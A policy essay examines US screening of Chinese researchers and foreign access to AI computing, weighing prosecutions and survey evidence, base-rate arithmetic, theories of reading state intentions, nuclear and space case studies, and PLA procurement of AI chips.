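In July 2021 prosecutors dropped charges against five visiting Chinese researchers, including a cancer researcher accused of lying on her visa application about serving in the Chinese army, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ's "China Initiative" Falters* (2021). In September a judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a mistrial, and a juror told The Intercept (2021) that it was "the most ridiculous case". In January 2022 a judge dismissed all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, because prosecutors had decided they could not prove them, according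 to Thomas (2022).

*'China Initiative' Prosecutions Winding Down* (Thomas, 2022) summarises three more cases that reached a result in one week of September 2022. A judge threw out the fraud convictions of Franklin Tao, a chemist in Kansas, but upheld a conviction for a false statement, which an appeals court overturned in 2024. Zhengdong Cheng of Texas A&M pleaded guilty to false statements to NASA after 13 months in custody, and agreed to repay a grant of $86,876 and pay a $20,000 fine. Mingqing Xiao, a mathematician, got a year's probation and a $600 fine for leaving a Chinese bank account off his tax returns.

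Even the convictions in these academic cases were for false statements or tax offences. H. Holden Thorp, the editor of the *Science* journals, wrote in *The China Initiative must end* (2022) that there was very little, if any, evidence that trade secrets had gone to China. That is too sweeping for the programme as a whole, since in November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation. Emily Weinstein, an analyst at Georgetown University, sensibly concluded that the Justice Department should keep research integrity cases separate from espionage cases, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022).

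The record is good evidence that prosecutors charged academics with more than they could prove, but weaker evidence of how much academics leaked, because someone can pass on secrets without leaving enough proof to convince a jury. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, an earlier study of charges under the Economic Espionage Act, found signs that the department prosecuted innocent Asian defendants more often than others, but likewise could not rule out that Chinese Americans had committed more espionage after 2009.

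Far more scientists lost their jobs through a quieter inquiry by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). From 2018 it asked about 100 institutions to investigate staff who might have concealed foreign ties. Mervis's *Pall of Suspicion* (2023) reports that 103 of the 246 scientists named in the NIH's letters had lost their jobs four years later. Michael Lauer, who ran the inquiry, defended it to ProPublica by asking how anyone could trust the data of scientists who lacked integrity. Science's *Fifty-four scientists have lost their jobs as a result of NIH probe* reports that about 63 per cent of investigations had come out "positive" by mid-2020. The inquiry concerned undisclosed ties, so a positive result did not mean that anything had leaked.

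### Deterred researchers and lost collaboration

Prosecutions and dismissals affected a few hundred people. Any larger harm is to scientists who changed their plans even though nobody had investigated them.

Yu Xie and four colleagues surveyed scientists of Chinese descent at American institutions for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), published in the journal PNAS in 2023, and received 1,304 responses. According to a summary by the Stanford research centre SCCEI, 61 per cent had considered leaving the United States and 45 per cent were avoiding applications for federal grants. The respondents were a convenience sample, meaning that whoever chose to answer was included, and frightened people had more reason to answer. The survey also has no comparison group and no figures from before 2018. Attacks on Asian Americans had risen during the pandemic, so the survey cannot separate fear of prosecution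 from fear of these attacks.

Xie's team also tracked scientists' moves using the addresses on their papers. After 2018, departures of China-born scientists rose by 75 per cent, and two thirds of those who left went to China. Some probably left for better offers, since China was recruiting heavily in the same years.

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used a stronger design, comparing 35,140 American life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 who had worked only with other foreigners. Its difference-in-differences method measures how each group changed after 2018 and treats the gap between the two changes as the effect. Relative to the other group, the scientists with Chinese ties published about 2 per cent fewer papers indexed in the biomedical database PubMed, and citations of their papers there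 fell by about 10 per cent. For someone who writes six papers a year, a 2 per cent drop is about one paper every eight years, so most of the damage is in the citations.

The gap opened in 2019, before the pandemic, which suggests Covid did not cause all of it. But Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the papers had become worse or other scientists had become less willing to cite them. The design also cannot separate the effect of the NIH letters from that of the China Initiative, which began in the same year as the letters. Scientists at universities with publicly known investigations did no worse than those elsewhere. This could mean that the fear was general, or that something other than the letters caused the decline.

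Federal funding fell as well. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 American scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked with colleagues from other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the second. Many in the first group changed topic, which reduced the loss in less sensitive fields but not in sensitive ones such as nanotechnology and electronics.

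Those scientists may have applied less often, or reviewers may have rejected them more often, and the funding records do not distinguish between the two. *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that reviewers are at least part of the reason. In its experiment, American policymakers and scientists evaluated research proposals that differed only in whether a key partner was in China or Germany. Both groups were less supportive when the partner was in China, and more often wanted conditions attached. Because nothing else varied, the partner's country caused the difference. The experiment does not settle whether the caution was mistaken, and people may be stricter or more lenient when real money is at stake.

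*Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union* (2022) found that joint papers by American and Chinese authors also began to decline in 2019, and fell more than those by Chinese and European authors. It attributes the drop to politics on both sides, so American screening can't be the only cause.

Visa refusals are the most direct effect of screening, because an official makes each decision. In 2021 Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology projected from the wording of Proclamation 10043 that it could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year. Even an exact count of refusals would not show how many of the students were harmless, because the State Department does not publish its reasons.

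Together, these studies make it very likely that suspicion did some harm to American science after 2018. They are much less precise about how much of the harm came from any one rule, and none covers access to computing.

### Leaks that nobody records

Supporters of screening reply that this evidence covers the harm from restrictions but not the harm from open access. A scientist who loses a grant knows it and can answer a survey, but a laboratory whose work ends up in a missile programme may never find out. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), from a technology policy institute in Washington, describes an "elaborate espionage ecosystem" that includes technology transfer disguised as collaboration. On this view, known cases are a small part of the total, and the prosecutions that failed did so mostly because espionage is hard to prove.

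Known cases have become more common. CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) lists 152 incidents, 74 per cent of them from 2010 or later. According to the survey, the government also became more willing to name China publicly, so the rise may partly reflect better reporting.

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) provides the best estimate of the damage, based on 164 disclosed incidents against American firms. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were about 40 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. Firms that thieves targeted but failed to steal from had no such fall, which is good evidence that the theft itself caused the harm. American exports in the affected industries fell by 60 per cent over a decade.

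These losses are large, but they come from the theft of secrets that companies were trying to keep, such as a sprinkler maker's pricing strategy. A laboratory that publishes everything has few such secrets to lose. Firms are also more likely to report a serious theft than a trivial one, so the average disclosed case is probably worse than the average theft. Chinese exports in the same industries did not rise, so even in these cases China did not simply gain what American firms lost.

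Universities have had serious leaks as well. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is sceptical of the threat, cites John Reece Roth, a Tennessee professor who exported data on plasma technology he had developed for military drones under an Air Force contract. The case shows that one academic can do real damage, though Cato regards him as an exception among cases that mostly have nothing to do with national security. Roth's case is not evidence against Reagan's rule, which protects only research that scientists ordinarily publish.

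Could both sides agree on a way to weigh a leak against a refusal? Suppose that a share *p* of requests would end in a harmful leak that a refusal would prevent. Let *L* be the damage from each leak and *B* the benefit of each harmless project. Refusing every request does more good than approving every request if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

If one request in 1,000 would lead to a leak, refusing them all is worthwhile only if the damage from the leak is more than 999 times the benefit of a harmless project. If one in 50 would, the damage has to be more than 49 times the benefit. Supporters of screening are right that a few losses can outweigh many refusals. For example, keeping a ship detector from helping to sink a destroyer would easily justify turning away 1,000 port studies.

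Nobody has published a credible value of *p* or *L* for foreign access to computing, and the two sides use different units. Critics count papers, citations, grants and careers. Kao and Tadepalli count revenue and exports. A defence ministry cares about military advantage, which neither set of measures captures. In its discussion of the NIH research, CSIS accepts that limiting Chinese access may be desirable for national security "regardless of the broader impact". A 10 per cent fall in citations will not persuade someone who holds that view to change it.

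Screening also causes losses that go unrecorded. Surveys of American scientists and publication data miss students who never applied and joint projects that never started. Supporters of screening can fairly say that the record of leaks is incomplete, but this is not evidence that the unrecorded leaks are large.

### What would justify refusing the ship team

Suppose the ship team works at a Chinese university and plans to publish its method. An official who followed this view would approve access by default. The official would not treat the university's country, a researcher's old degree, or the finished model's ability to find a destroyer as grounds for refusal, since many harmless projects share these features.

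Evidence of a specific harm would have to connect this team to a military use. A contract with the navy would be enough, as would training labels for frigates and destroyers that the team could not explain. If the sponsor had a right to the weights and already sold software to a missile unit, that would probably be enough too. The official would also have to show that the chips would add something to what a navy could already get. That may be difficult, since in 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit helped release an open collection of radar images for finding ships that do not broadcast their position. The size of the request might be a better argument, because a large general model of satellite imagery is harder to get than an ordinary ship detector.

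Supporters of this view would argue for the team in different ways. Scientists would defend its right to publish but have no particular reason to defend its access to 1,000 chips. A vendor would be willing to sell it 10,000. The Chinese government would object to a refusal based on the university's location, and Jervis's followers would care a good deal about how the US government explained a refusal.

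The main practical weakness is that somebody has to find the evidence of harm. A chip seller has no intelligence reports, and it has little reason to ask questions if access is open by default. Most of the evidence would have to come from governments, which often keep it secret. The team might then be told that it was refused because of a specific harm, but not what the harm was, much like a visa applicant under Proclamation 10043.

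Evidence can also arrive late, for example if the team takes a naval contract halfway through the project. Open access is therefore easier to defend for rented computing, which the operator can still cut off, than for sales.

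## Whether activity can reveal purpose

An official who must show a specific harm before refusing access needs evidence, and most of the evidence a supplier can collect is about what its customers do. Monitoring and licence conditions rely on the same kind of evidence. If purpose is hard to infer from activity, all of these approaches lose much of their value, and screening by country or affiliation looks better.

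The ship team's work would be hard to interpret even with perfect monitoring. One training run can serve both a harbour and a missile battery, and the military use may begin years later, when there is nothing left to observe. The parties involved could also give different but honest accounts of the work's purpose. The doctoral student wants a thesis, the university wants the grant, the sponsor wants a product it can sell to anyone, and the government may want to know where foreign destroyers are.

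### Reading the intentions of states

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about a larger version of this problem. In his 1978 article on the security dilemma, Jervis asked whether a government can tell if a neighbour is preparing to defend itself or to attack. If it can, he argued, peaceful states can recognise each other, everyone gets some warning of aggression, and governments can agree to ban the weapons that mainly help an attacker.

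The same weapon can often be used for both attack and defence. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, said a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". German tanks broke through the Ardennes in 1940, but French tanks held in a concentrated reserve could have cut them off. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft weapons, which look purely defensive.

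Jervis did not think the task was hopeless. Some cases are clear even when the line is blurred, and most delegations at those talks agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were especially useful to an attacker. He also noticed that governments pay most attention to actions a peaceful state would have no reason to take, such as building transport links with no commercial value. This is probably the best guide to the ship case. A port project would also rent chips and train an image model, so neither activity helps reveal the purpose, but it would have no obvious reason to label twenty classes of warship. Jervis warned, though, that such inferences often go wrong because states underestimate how threatening they look to others.

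Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, is much more pessimistic. He gives his reasons in an International Security policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*. Only a handful of people know a government's plans for using force, and they can lie. A country's political system is a poor guide, since in his view democracies are no more peaceful than other states. Its behaviour is not a much better guide. Great powers rarely disarm enough to prove anything, and they need a mix of weapons for their many missions. Their past conduct is informative only if the leader, the goals and the circumstances have stayed the same. Even someone who knew a government's plans today could not know its plans in ten years.

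In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015), Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato in the same journal. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd had both argued in earlier books that actions carry information when they require a sacrifice. A promise that requires none is weak evidence because a liar can make it too, but a government planning an attack would be unlikely to scrap the forces it needs. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* applies the idea to AI and suggests that governments make pledges that would harm them politically, reputationally or financially if they broke them. A supplier could also apply it by asking a customer to let an independent expert examine the training labels. This would delay an honest port team by a few days, whereas a naval contractor might lose the project.

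In a 2021 book, Rosato argued that even states that supposedly trusted each other, such as Britain and the United States during their "great rapprochement", remained suspicious. If he is right, governments seldom become confident about each other's intentions. Evidence can still be useful if it changes how likely they think a hostile purpose is. An export official who goes from thinking it 5 per cent likely to thinking it 30 per cent likely is still far from certain, but the change may be enough to add conditions or ask for a smaller shipment of chips.

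Rosato's point about the future is harder to answer, and it matters most when a supplier cannot take back what it has provided. Jervis compared Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, but Austria would by then have been in grave danger. A company that sells chips is in roughly Austria's position, whereas an operator that rents them out can wait, as Britain could, because it can cut a customer off.

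### Which signs people use

These theories concern what observers should conclude. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) examines which signs they rely on in practice. It uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study British views of Nazi Germany and American views of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term.

Political leaders relied heavily on personal impressions. Neville Chamberlain and other British ministers gave weight to Hitler's private assurances, which he could give whether or not he meant them, and Reagan changed his mind about Soviet aims partly because of his meetings with Mikhail Gorbachev. Intelligence services preferred to count weapons. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and they usually judged the likelihood of war from such estimates.

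Yarhi-Milo did not test whether leaders or intelligence services judged better, but the British record gives little support to either method. Suppliers could make both mistakes. An account manager might trust a likeable professor on vivid evidence that is easy to fake, while the monitoring staff might rely on chip-hours, which are reliable but don't reveal the professor's plans. She also found circular reasoning in American estimates. Analysts projected Soviet forces from assumptions about Soviet aims, then inferred Soviet aims from those projections. An export official could do the same by treating a university as military because it wants so many chips, then treating the chips as dangerous because the university is military.

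People's prior beliefs also affect how they read new evidence. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, did not change his view of Soviet intentions even when Gorbachev made costly concessions. *Price of Peace* reports survey experiments on the Iran nuclear deal in which people's interpretation of a costly signal likewise depended on their prior beliefs. Two officials could therefore look at the same usage records from a Chinese university and become more certain of opposite conclusions.

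### Where AI training falls

The purpose of some technologies is much easier to judge than that of others. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) rate technologies on two scales, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the equipment's physical features, how much military and civilian development differ, how users deploy the technology, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends partly on how little each additional use costs.

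The two scales matter together because inspectors need to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and if the technology is also widespread, a close look exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies and found that arms control mostly failed where both problems were severe, as with drones, cyber weapons and, from the 1970s, spacecraft. When Washington and Moscow discussed banning anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets wanted to include the Space Shuttle because a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. American officials refused, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify that the shuttle was harmless.

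AI training ranks near the bottom of the first scale because military and civilian projects look alike until late in development. A detector built for ports and one built for a navy use the same chips and buildings. Their development is the same until someone chooses the training images and labels, and sometimes until the final round of training. Deployment is easier to classify, since a detector connected to a missile battery is plainly military, but training is over by then. Converting a civilian detector to military use can take days on one server, far less time than converting a commercial shipyard to build warships.

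Training also belongs near the top of the second scale. The same methods and hardware serve translation, medicine and shopping, and copying a finished model costs almost nothing. An inspector who reads a company's training code may learn how its other products work. Vaynman and Volpe therefore expect governments to refuse AI inspections, and predict that attempts to control military AI by agreement will fail.

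The largest training runs are easier to find than small ones but not much easier to inspect. A few companies carry them out at huge sites, which makes them look more like uranium enrichment plants, and governments do accept nuclear inspectors. However, an enrichment plant is cut off from most of the economy, so an inspector there learns little about anything else. A large general model ends up in thousands of products, so inspecting it could reveal much more about unrelated activity.

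A better reason to be careful with this placing is that Vaynman and Volpe studied weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. Their theory is also about rival governments, neither of which can make the other accept inspectors. A university that wants 1,000 chips needs the supplier's consent, so it may agree to an inspection that its government would never allow at a military base. The supplier can therefore get access more easily than an arms control negotiator could, but it has just as much trouble interpreting what it sees.

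### What a warning is worth

Even if a test could reveal something about purpose, its value would depend on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are military.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, 50 are military. The test flags 90 per cent of the military requests and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. The second column below repeats the calculation for a base rate of 20 per cent.

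| | 50 military requests in 10,000 | 2,000 military requests in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Military requests flagged | 45 | 1,800 |
| Civilian requests flagged | About 498 | 400 |
| All requests flagged | About 543 | 2,200 |
| Military share of those flagged | About 8% | About 82% |
| Military requests missed | 5 | 200 |

In the first case, an official who refused every flagged request would turn away eleven civilian teams for each military one. In the second case, with the same test, more than four out of five of the teams the official refused would be military.

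A military request is 18 times as likely to set off the test as a civilian one (90 per cent divided by 5 per cent), so a flag multiplies the odds of a military purpose by 18. In the first case, the odds rise from 1 to 199 to 18 to 199, or about 8 per cent. In the second, they rise from 1 to 4 to 18 to 4, or about 82 per cent. A flag from this test is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than one request in 19 is military.

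A signal that is equally likely under both purposes does not change the odds between them. If 2,000 of 10,000 requests are for naval ship detectors and the rest are for port detectors, and 95 per cent of each group produce power readings typical of an image model, then 1,900 naval and 7,600 port projects show the signal. The naval share of those 9,500 projects is 20 per cent, the same as before the readings. Better sensors would make the operator more certain that the customer is training an image model, but not of what the model is for. The high accuracies in the workload experiments are for telling kinds of computation apart, so they cannot be used as accuracies for identifying purpose.

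Combining different kinds of evidence is more promising. If an official put the 543 flagged requests through a second test of the same quality, and the two tests made unrelated mistakes, about 62 per cent of the requests flagged twice would be military. A project description and an interview with its author would not meet that condition, because someone who lies well would pass both.

#### Why this favours screening by group

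The calculation gives supporters of group screening a strong argument. They can say that officials should first screen groups with a high base rate, because a test that is nearly useless when applied to everyone works well on such groups.

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 requests come from institutes with close defence ties and that 20 of those are military. The test flags 18 of the military requests and 4 of the civilian ones, so about 82 per cent of its flags in this group are right. Among the other 9,900 requests, only about 5 per cent of its flags are right, but that group includes the remaining 30 military requests. An official who looked only at institutes with close defence ties would therefore miss more than half of the military requests.

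Any estimate of whether a request has a military purpose depends on the starting assumptions, and nobody has measured the base rate of military projects among foreign requests for AI computing. Records of past cases are a poor substitute, because officials find more cases in the groups they investigate most. A group with more known cases may have more military projects, or it may have had more investigators.

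The base rate of military requests depends on how "military" is defined. It could be very low if the term covers only requests from teams that have a military customer today. It could be many times higher if the term covers any request whose results reach an armed force within fifteen years, and tests of present activity would then miss most of the cases.

### A research reactor in India

India's CIRUS reactor would count as civilian under the first definition and military under the second. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply the reactor, and the United States agreed to supply the heavy water it needed. India promised both governments that it would use the reactor and heavy water for peaceful purposes. Neither agreement provided for international inspections.

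India's CIRUS reactor started up in 1960. Scientists used it for experiments and to make isotopes for medicine and industry, as they would have done whatever the government planned. Its uranium fuel also produced plutonium, which India wanted for a civilian purpose, to fuel a later generation of power reactors. India opened a plant to extract the plutonium in 1964. On 18 May 1974, it exploded a nuclear device that contained plutonium from CIRUS.

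For most of those years, the programme would have looked peaceful to an observer. An American intelligence estimate of 1963 described the early stages of the plutonium route to a bomb as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". India also had no single, steady intention to discover. Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister in 1956, publicly opposed nuclear weapons, while some of his scientists may have wanted the option from early on. Indira Gandhi approved preparations for the test in 1972, so a Canadian official who had interviewed everyone involved in 1956 might have heard only honest answers and still not foreseen the test.

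Even India's nuclear test did not settle the argument about purpose. India called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, an idea that had some precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union had both studied using nuclear explosives for digging. Canada regarded the test as a breach and ended nuclear cooperation. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, who had led the scientific work, said the device had been a bomb.

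Inspectors at CIRUS could have worked out how much plutonium it made. A reactor of this kind produces roughly one gram for each megawatt of heat it generates over a day. CIRUS ran at up to 40 megawatts, so 250 days at full power would have produced about 10 kilograms a year, and the 1974 device is thought to have used about six. By counting fuel rods and checking the extraction plant, inspectors could have noticed if any plutonium had gone missing, but they could not have known what the government meant to do with the plutonium still in its store.

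CIRUS is good evidence that a civilian project can take 14 years to turn military, and that a promise of "peaceful purposes" is difficult to enforce when nobody has defined the term. It is not evidence of how often civilian projects turn military, because CIRUS is famous for having been used to make plutonium for a nuclear explosion, and many other research reactors never contributed to a weapon.

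### A space antenna in Argentina

China's deep-space station in the Argentine province of Neuquén is a harder case, because nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether it has a military purpose. The station has a 35-metre dish and stands on about 200 hectares that China may use for 50 years. China Satellite Launch and Tracking Control General, which built it, belonged to the Chinese armed forces. Argentina may use a tenth of the antenna's time, and the two governments agreed in a 2016 protocol that the station was for civilian use only.

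China's large antenna in western Argentina is what one would expect from a peaceful space programme. The Earth turns, so a country that sends probes to the Moon and Mars needs antennas on different sides of the planet to stay in contact with them. The station supported the Chang'e 4 probe, which landed on the far side of the Moon in January 2019. The European Space Agency runs a 35-metre dish in the neighbouring province of Mendoza for much the same reasons.

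American officials worry mainly about who operates the station. A dish like this could also follow satellites or listen to their signals, and China's armed forces would find both useful. But the military connection is weaker evidence of a military purpose than it seems, because Chinese military organisations have long run the country's launches and tracking network, including for scientific missions. They would probably be at the station whatever its purpose. By contrast, a military operator at the European station would be very surprising.

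Argentine officials inspected the site in April 2024 and, according to press accounts, found nothing irregular. Inspectors can check who works there, what equipment is there, and which frequencies it can use. That could rule out some concerns, such as an undeclared radar. But a visit lasts only a day or two, and the staff know about it in advance.

A continuous record of where the dish points would be much more useful. At 8.4 gigahertz, which many deep-space probes use, a 35-metre dish has a beam about 0.07 degrees wide, or a seventh of the Moon's apparent width. Astronomers can calculate where a probe is at any moment. If the dish were tracking Chinese probes, the record would match their positions, and an hour pointed at another country's communications satellite would stand out. Jervis's point about actions with no innocent reason applies well here, because some civilian and military uses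 require pointing the beam in different directions.

The record would have to come from sensors that the operator could not alter. A receiver outside the fence might pick up the dish's transmissions, but a dish that is only listening emits nothing to detect. Some uses would remain ambiguous even with a perfect record. Following a Chinese satellite could be routine maintenance or practice for a war, and the signals may be encrypted. The station might also do nothing military for 20 years and then become valuable in the first hour of a conflict. No inspection today could rule that out, since the same equipment would serve both purposes.

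### Judging capability and the route to diversion

An official could set intent aside and ask what the access would make possible, who else could get the result, and what they would still need before they could use it. In 1956 those questions had fairly good answers. The CIRUS reactor could make enough plutonium each year for at least one bomb, India would own the plutonium from its own fuel, and India would need an extraction plant to separate it. A supplier worried about a bomb could have insisted on taking back the used fuel, regardless of what it thought Nehru intended.

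For the ship team, the same questions suggest measures that don't require guessing anyone's motives. The official could offer fewer chips, rent them instead of selling them, and approve a general model of satellite imagery only if the sponsor had no right to the weights.

A supplier that limits what each customer gets also avoids part of the base-rate problem. Nobody knows what share of requests end in a harmful leak, but the limits reduce the damage from each leak, whether one request in 50 leads to a leak or one in 5,000. Jervis makes a similar argument about Britain, that a country that loses little when it misjudges someone can risk trusting more people.

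Judging capability also has drawbacks. Many harmless users need as much computing as dangerous ones do, so a strict cap hurts climate scientists along with weapons designers. Small military models would escape a looser cap, and an ordinary ship detector would fall under almost any cap. Capability also depends on data and skill, which a chip seller cannot measure. Limits on chips become less effective as developers learn to train the same model with fewer of them.

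Officials who focus on capability don't have to guess what a doctoral student is planning, but they still have to decide which states to fear. To trace a route to "the navy", an official must have decided whose navy matters. The Brazilian company that builds targeting systems has a shorter route to an armed force than the Chinese port authority does, but Washington worries more about the port authority. That worry rests on a judgement about what the two governments might do, and Rosato thinks nobody can make that kind of judgement with confidence.

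Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments set rules for behaviour with technologies like AI and watch the effects, instead of limiting what anyone possesses. They admit that a government could then respond only after the damage. That may be tolerable for a rented account that an operator can close, but it would have helped Canada little in 1974, when India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied.

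Experts disagree about whether activity can reveal purpose, but researchers could test it. They would collect completed training projects whose users are known, half civilian and half military, and match them so that both halves used similar models and amounts of computing. A defence ministry would have to share some of its contractors' projects. Assessors who did not know which projects were military would first see only what an operator normally records, then the labels and training pictures, and finally the names of the sponsors and customers. At each stage, they would estimate the chance that each project was military. Some of the military teams should try to disguise their work, because military users might do so in practice.

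Such a trial would need to be fairly large. If the assessors wrongly flagged 5 of 100 civilian projects, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 11 per cent, and a flag's value as evidence would vary by a factor of more than five. With 50 wrong flags among 1,000 projects, the range would narrow to roughly 4 to 7 per cent. Researchers would also have to follow the civilian projects for a decade or more to see which changed hands.

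If the assessors did no better than chance with the operator's records alone, monitoring could still enforce limits on the amount of computing but would reveal little about its purpose. If they did well once they saw the labels, the next question would be whether customers should have to show them. Most likely, records of computation would reveal almost nothing about purpose, while labels and customers would reveal a good deal about what a project is for today. A trial would not measure how often civilian work reaches armed forces, so that base rate has to come from other evidence.

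## How often civilian access reaches armed forces

Most of the public evidence on how often civilian work ends up with an armed force concerns China, and much of it comes from the Chinese armed forces. Units of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) advertise many of their planned purchases and often name the winning bidder. Researchers abroad collect these notices and search them for AI companies, civilian universities and American chips.

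Such notices are good evidence that a military body wanted something. They are much weaker evidence that the body obtained it, used it, or gained an ability it would otherwise have lacked, though people draw these conclusions from them too.

### A command system or a set of incentives

Chinese leaders have tried for decades to make civilian and military industry help each other. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces this effort to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping began encouraging state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it central to his defence policy. Under fusion, the PLA is supposed to draw on civilian technology, and civilian companies are supposed to compete for defence contracts. Officials now use the term less in public, but their aims for the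 defence sector have not changed.

Some analysts describe fusion as a system of command. FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank, wrote in 2025 that fusion "will ensure the rapid weaponization of any private-sector innovation". American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* (2025) argues that any export of advanced AI chips to China "must be understood as supporting its military".

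Others see military-civil fusion as a set of incentives that works in some places and not in others. Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in 2021 that Americans often confused what Beijing hoped to achieve through fusion with what it had achieved. The South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US* reports that the promise to let private firms bid for defence orders went mostly unfulfilled for decades. Beijing stepped up the policy in 2016, and private firms have since become important in defence procurement, though red tape and corruption still hold them back.

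The share of companies that sell to the PLA today is a poor guide to what it could use in a war if Beijing can take any civilian model it wants. If companies instead help mainly when it is profitable, this base rate will vary with the field and the price, and researchers could in principle measure it.

The procurement data fit the incentive view better. McFaul and colleagues counted 3,789 organisations that bid for AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024, and more than half of them won nothing. Bidders had commercial reasons to try, since a public contract can lead to more profitable secret ones, and registered military suppliers get subsidies. But a government that ordered a company to hand over its model would not advertise the order, so public tenders are poor evidence of whether such orders exist.

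The drone maker Sichuan Tengden may have become a PLA supplier through either its founder's ambition or state direction. A former engineer at a state aircraft institute founded it in 2016, and two regional governments soon invested. It later sold a combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, one of the first known cases of a company outside state ownership supplying the PLA with a complete weapon system.

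### Who sells AI to the PLA

McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's CSET collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from January 2023 to December 2024. They searched for keywords, used a language model to check each notice against a definition, and settled disagreements by hand. They then looked up the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Some notices had no price, so the values below are incomplete.

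| Type of supplier | Organisations | Value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | About $747,000 |
| Companies that report no state owner | 243 | $100.8 million | About $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | About $161,000 |

Companies that report no state owner make up 72 per cent of these suppliers but earned only 26 per cent of the money. They are also less civilian than the lack of a state owner suggests. The most successful of them, iFlytek Digital, split off in 2021 from a speech-recognition company on the Entity List, and executives of that company kept a stake. Another advertises military drones that fly in swarms. A company that set out to sell drones to an army was a military supplier from the start, so it has not diverted anything. The study does not establish how many of the 243 companies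 mainly serve civilian customers.

The universities are better evidence that civilian institutions do military work. Of the 51 that won at least two contracts, 22 were rated medium or low risk, or were not listed, in an Australian think tank's tracker of military-linked universities. East China Normal University, which the tracker rates as low risk, won a contract for software that helps unmanned vehicles navigate. Tsinghua won seven contracts, including one for virtual targets to test the AI in drones. A supplier that relied on such a tracker to clear its customers would have missed much of this work.

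The 51 universities are roughly 4 per cent of the 1,300 or so in China that grant degrees. The share must be much higher among universities that are strong in AI. But a foreign supplier has to judge one laboratory's request, and neither figure measures the share of projects that are military. Tsinghua's seven contracts in two years are a tiny part of its researchers' work. The count is almost certainly too low, as the study acknowledges, because it leaves out classified contracts.

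The ship-detection team would have reason to expect military interest. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, read more than 9,000 PLA requests for proposals from the same two years and found many seeking ways to detect American naval vessels on and under the sea. Dalian Maritime University was among the civilian universities that won AI contracts from the PLA, though not necessarily for ship detection.

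Most of the requests were for short, low-budget projects, often lasting three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. None was for a major weapons system. The requests show what PLA units wanted, but the 2,857 awards cannot be used to calculate what share of them succeeded, because the PLA does not publish every award. Outsiders also cannot easily check the study's reading of the requests, because they are no longer online and the study quotes them without references.

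### From a request to a chip in use

In June 2026, WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* announced a study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of the records named a particular chip, with Nvidia's A100 appearing in 177 and the H100 in 58. WireScreen sells data on Chinese companies, and the word "acquiring" in its title is stronger than most of these records support. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, reporting on the same study, notes that the records do not indicate whether the controlled items reached the military. The A100 count may also include requests from before October 2022, when BIS restricted the chip.

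Some of the records show more than an interest in buying. The National University of Defense Technology, a military university on the Entity List, awarded a contract worth about $55 million for a cluster of 474 machines. The award doesn't show that the machines were delivered, and WireScreen found failed tenders and suppliers who ran short of chips.

One of WireScreen's cases comes close to what a seller of chips to civilian customers would worry about. The PLA's logistics force awarded Paratera, a commercial company that rents out computing, a contract worth about $2.8 million for time on its chips. In an arrangement like this, the chips stay in a civilian data centre and the military uses them over a network, so an inspector counting the machines would find none missing.

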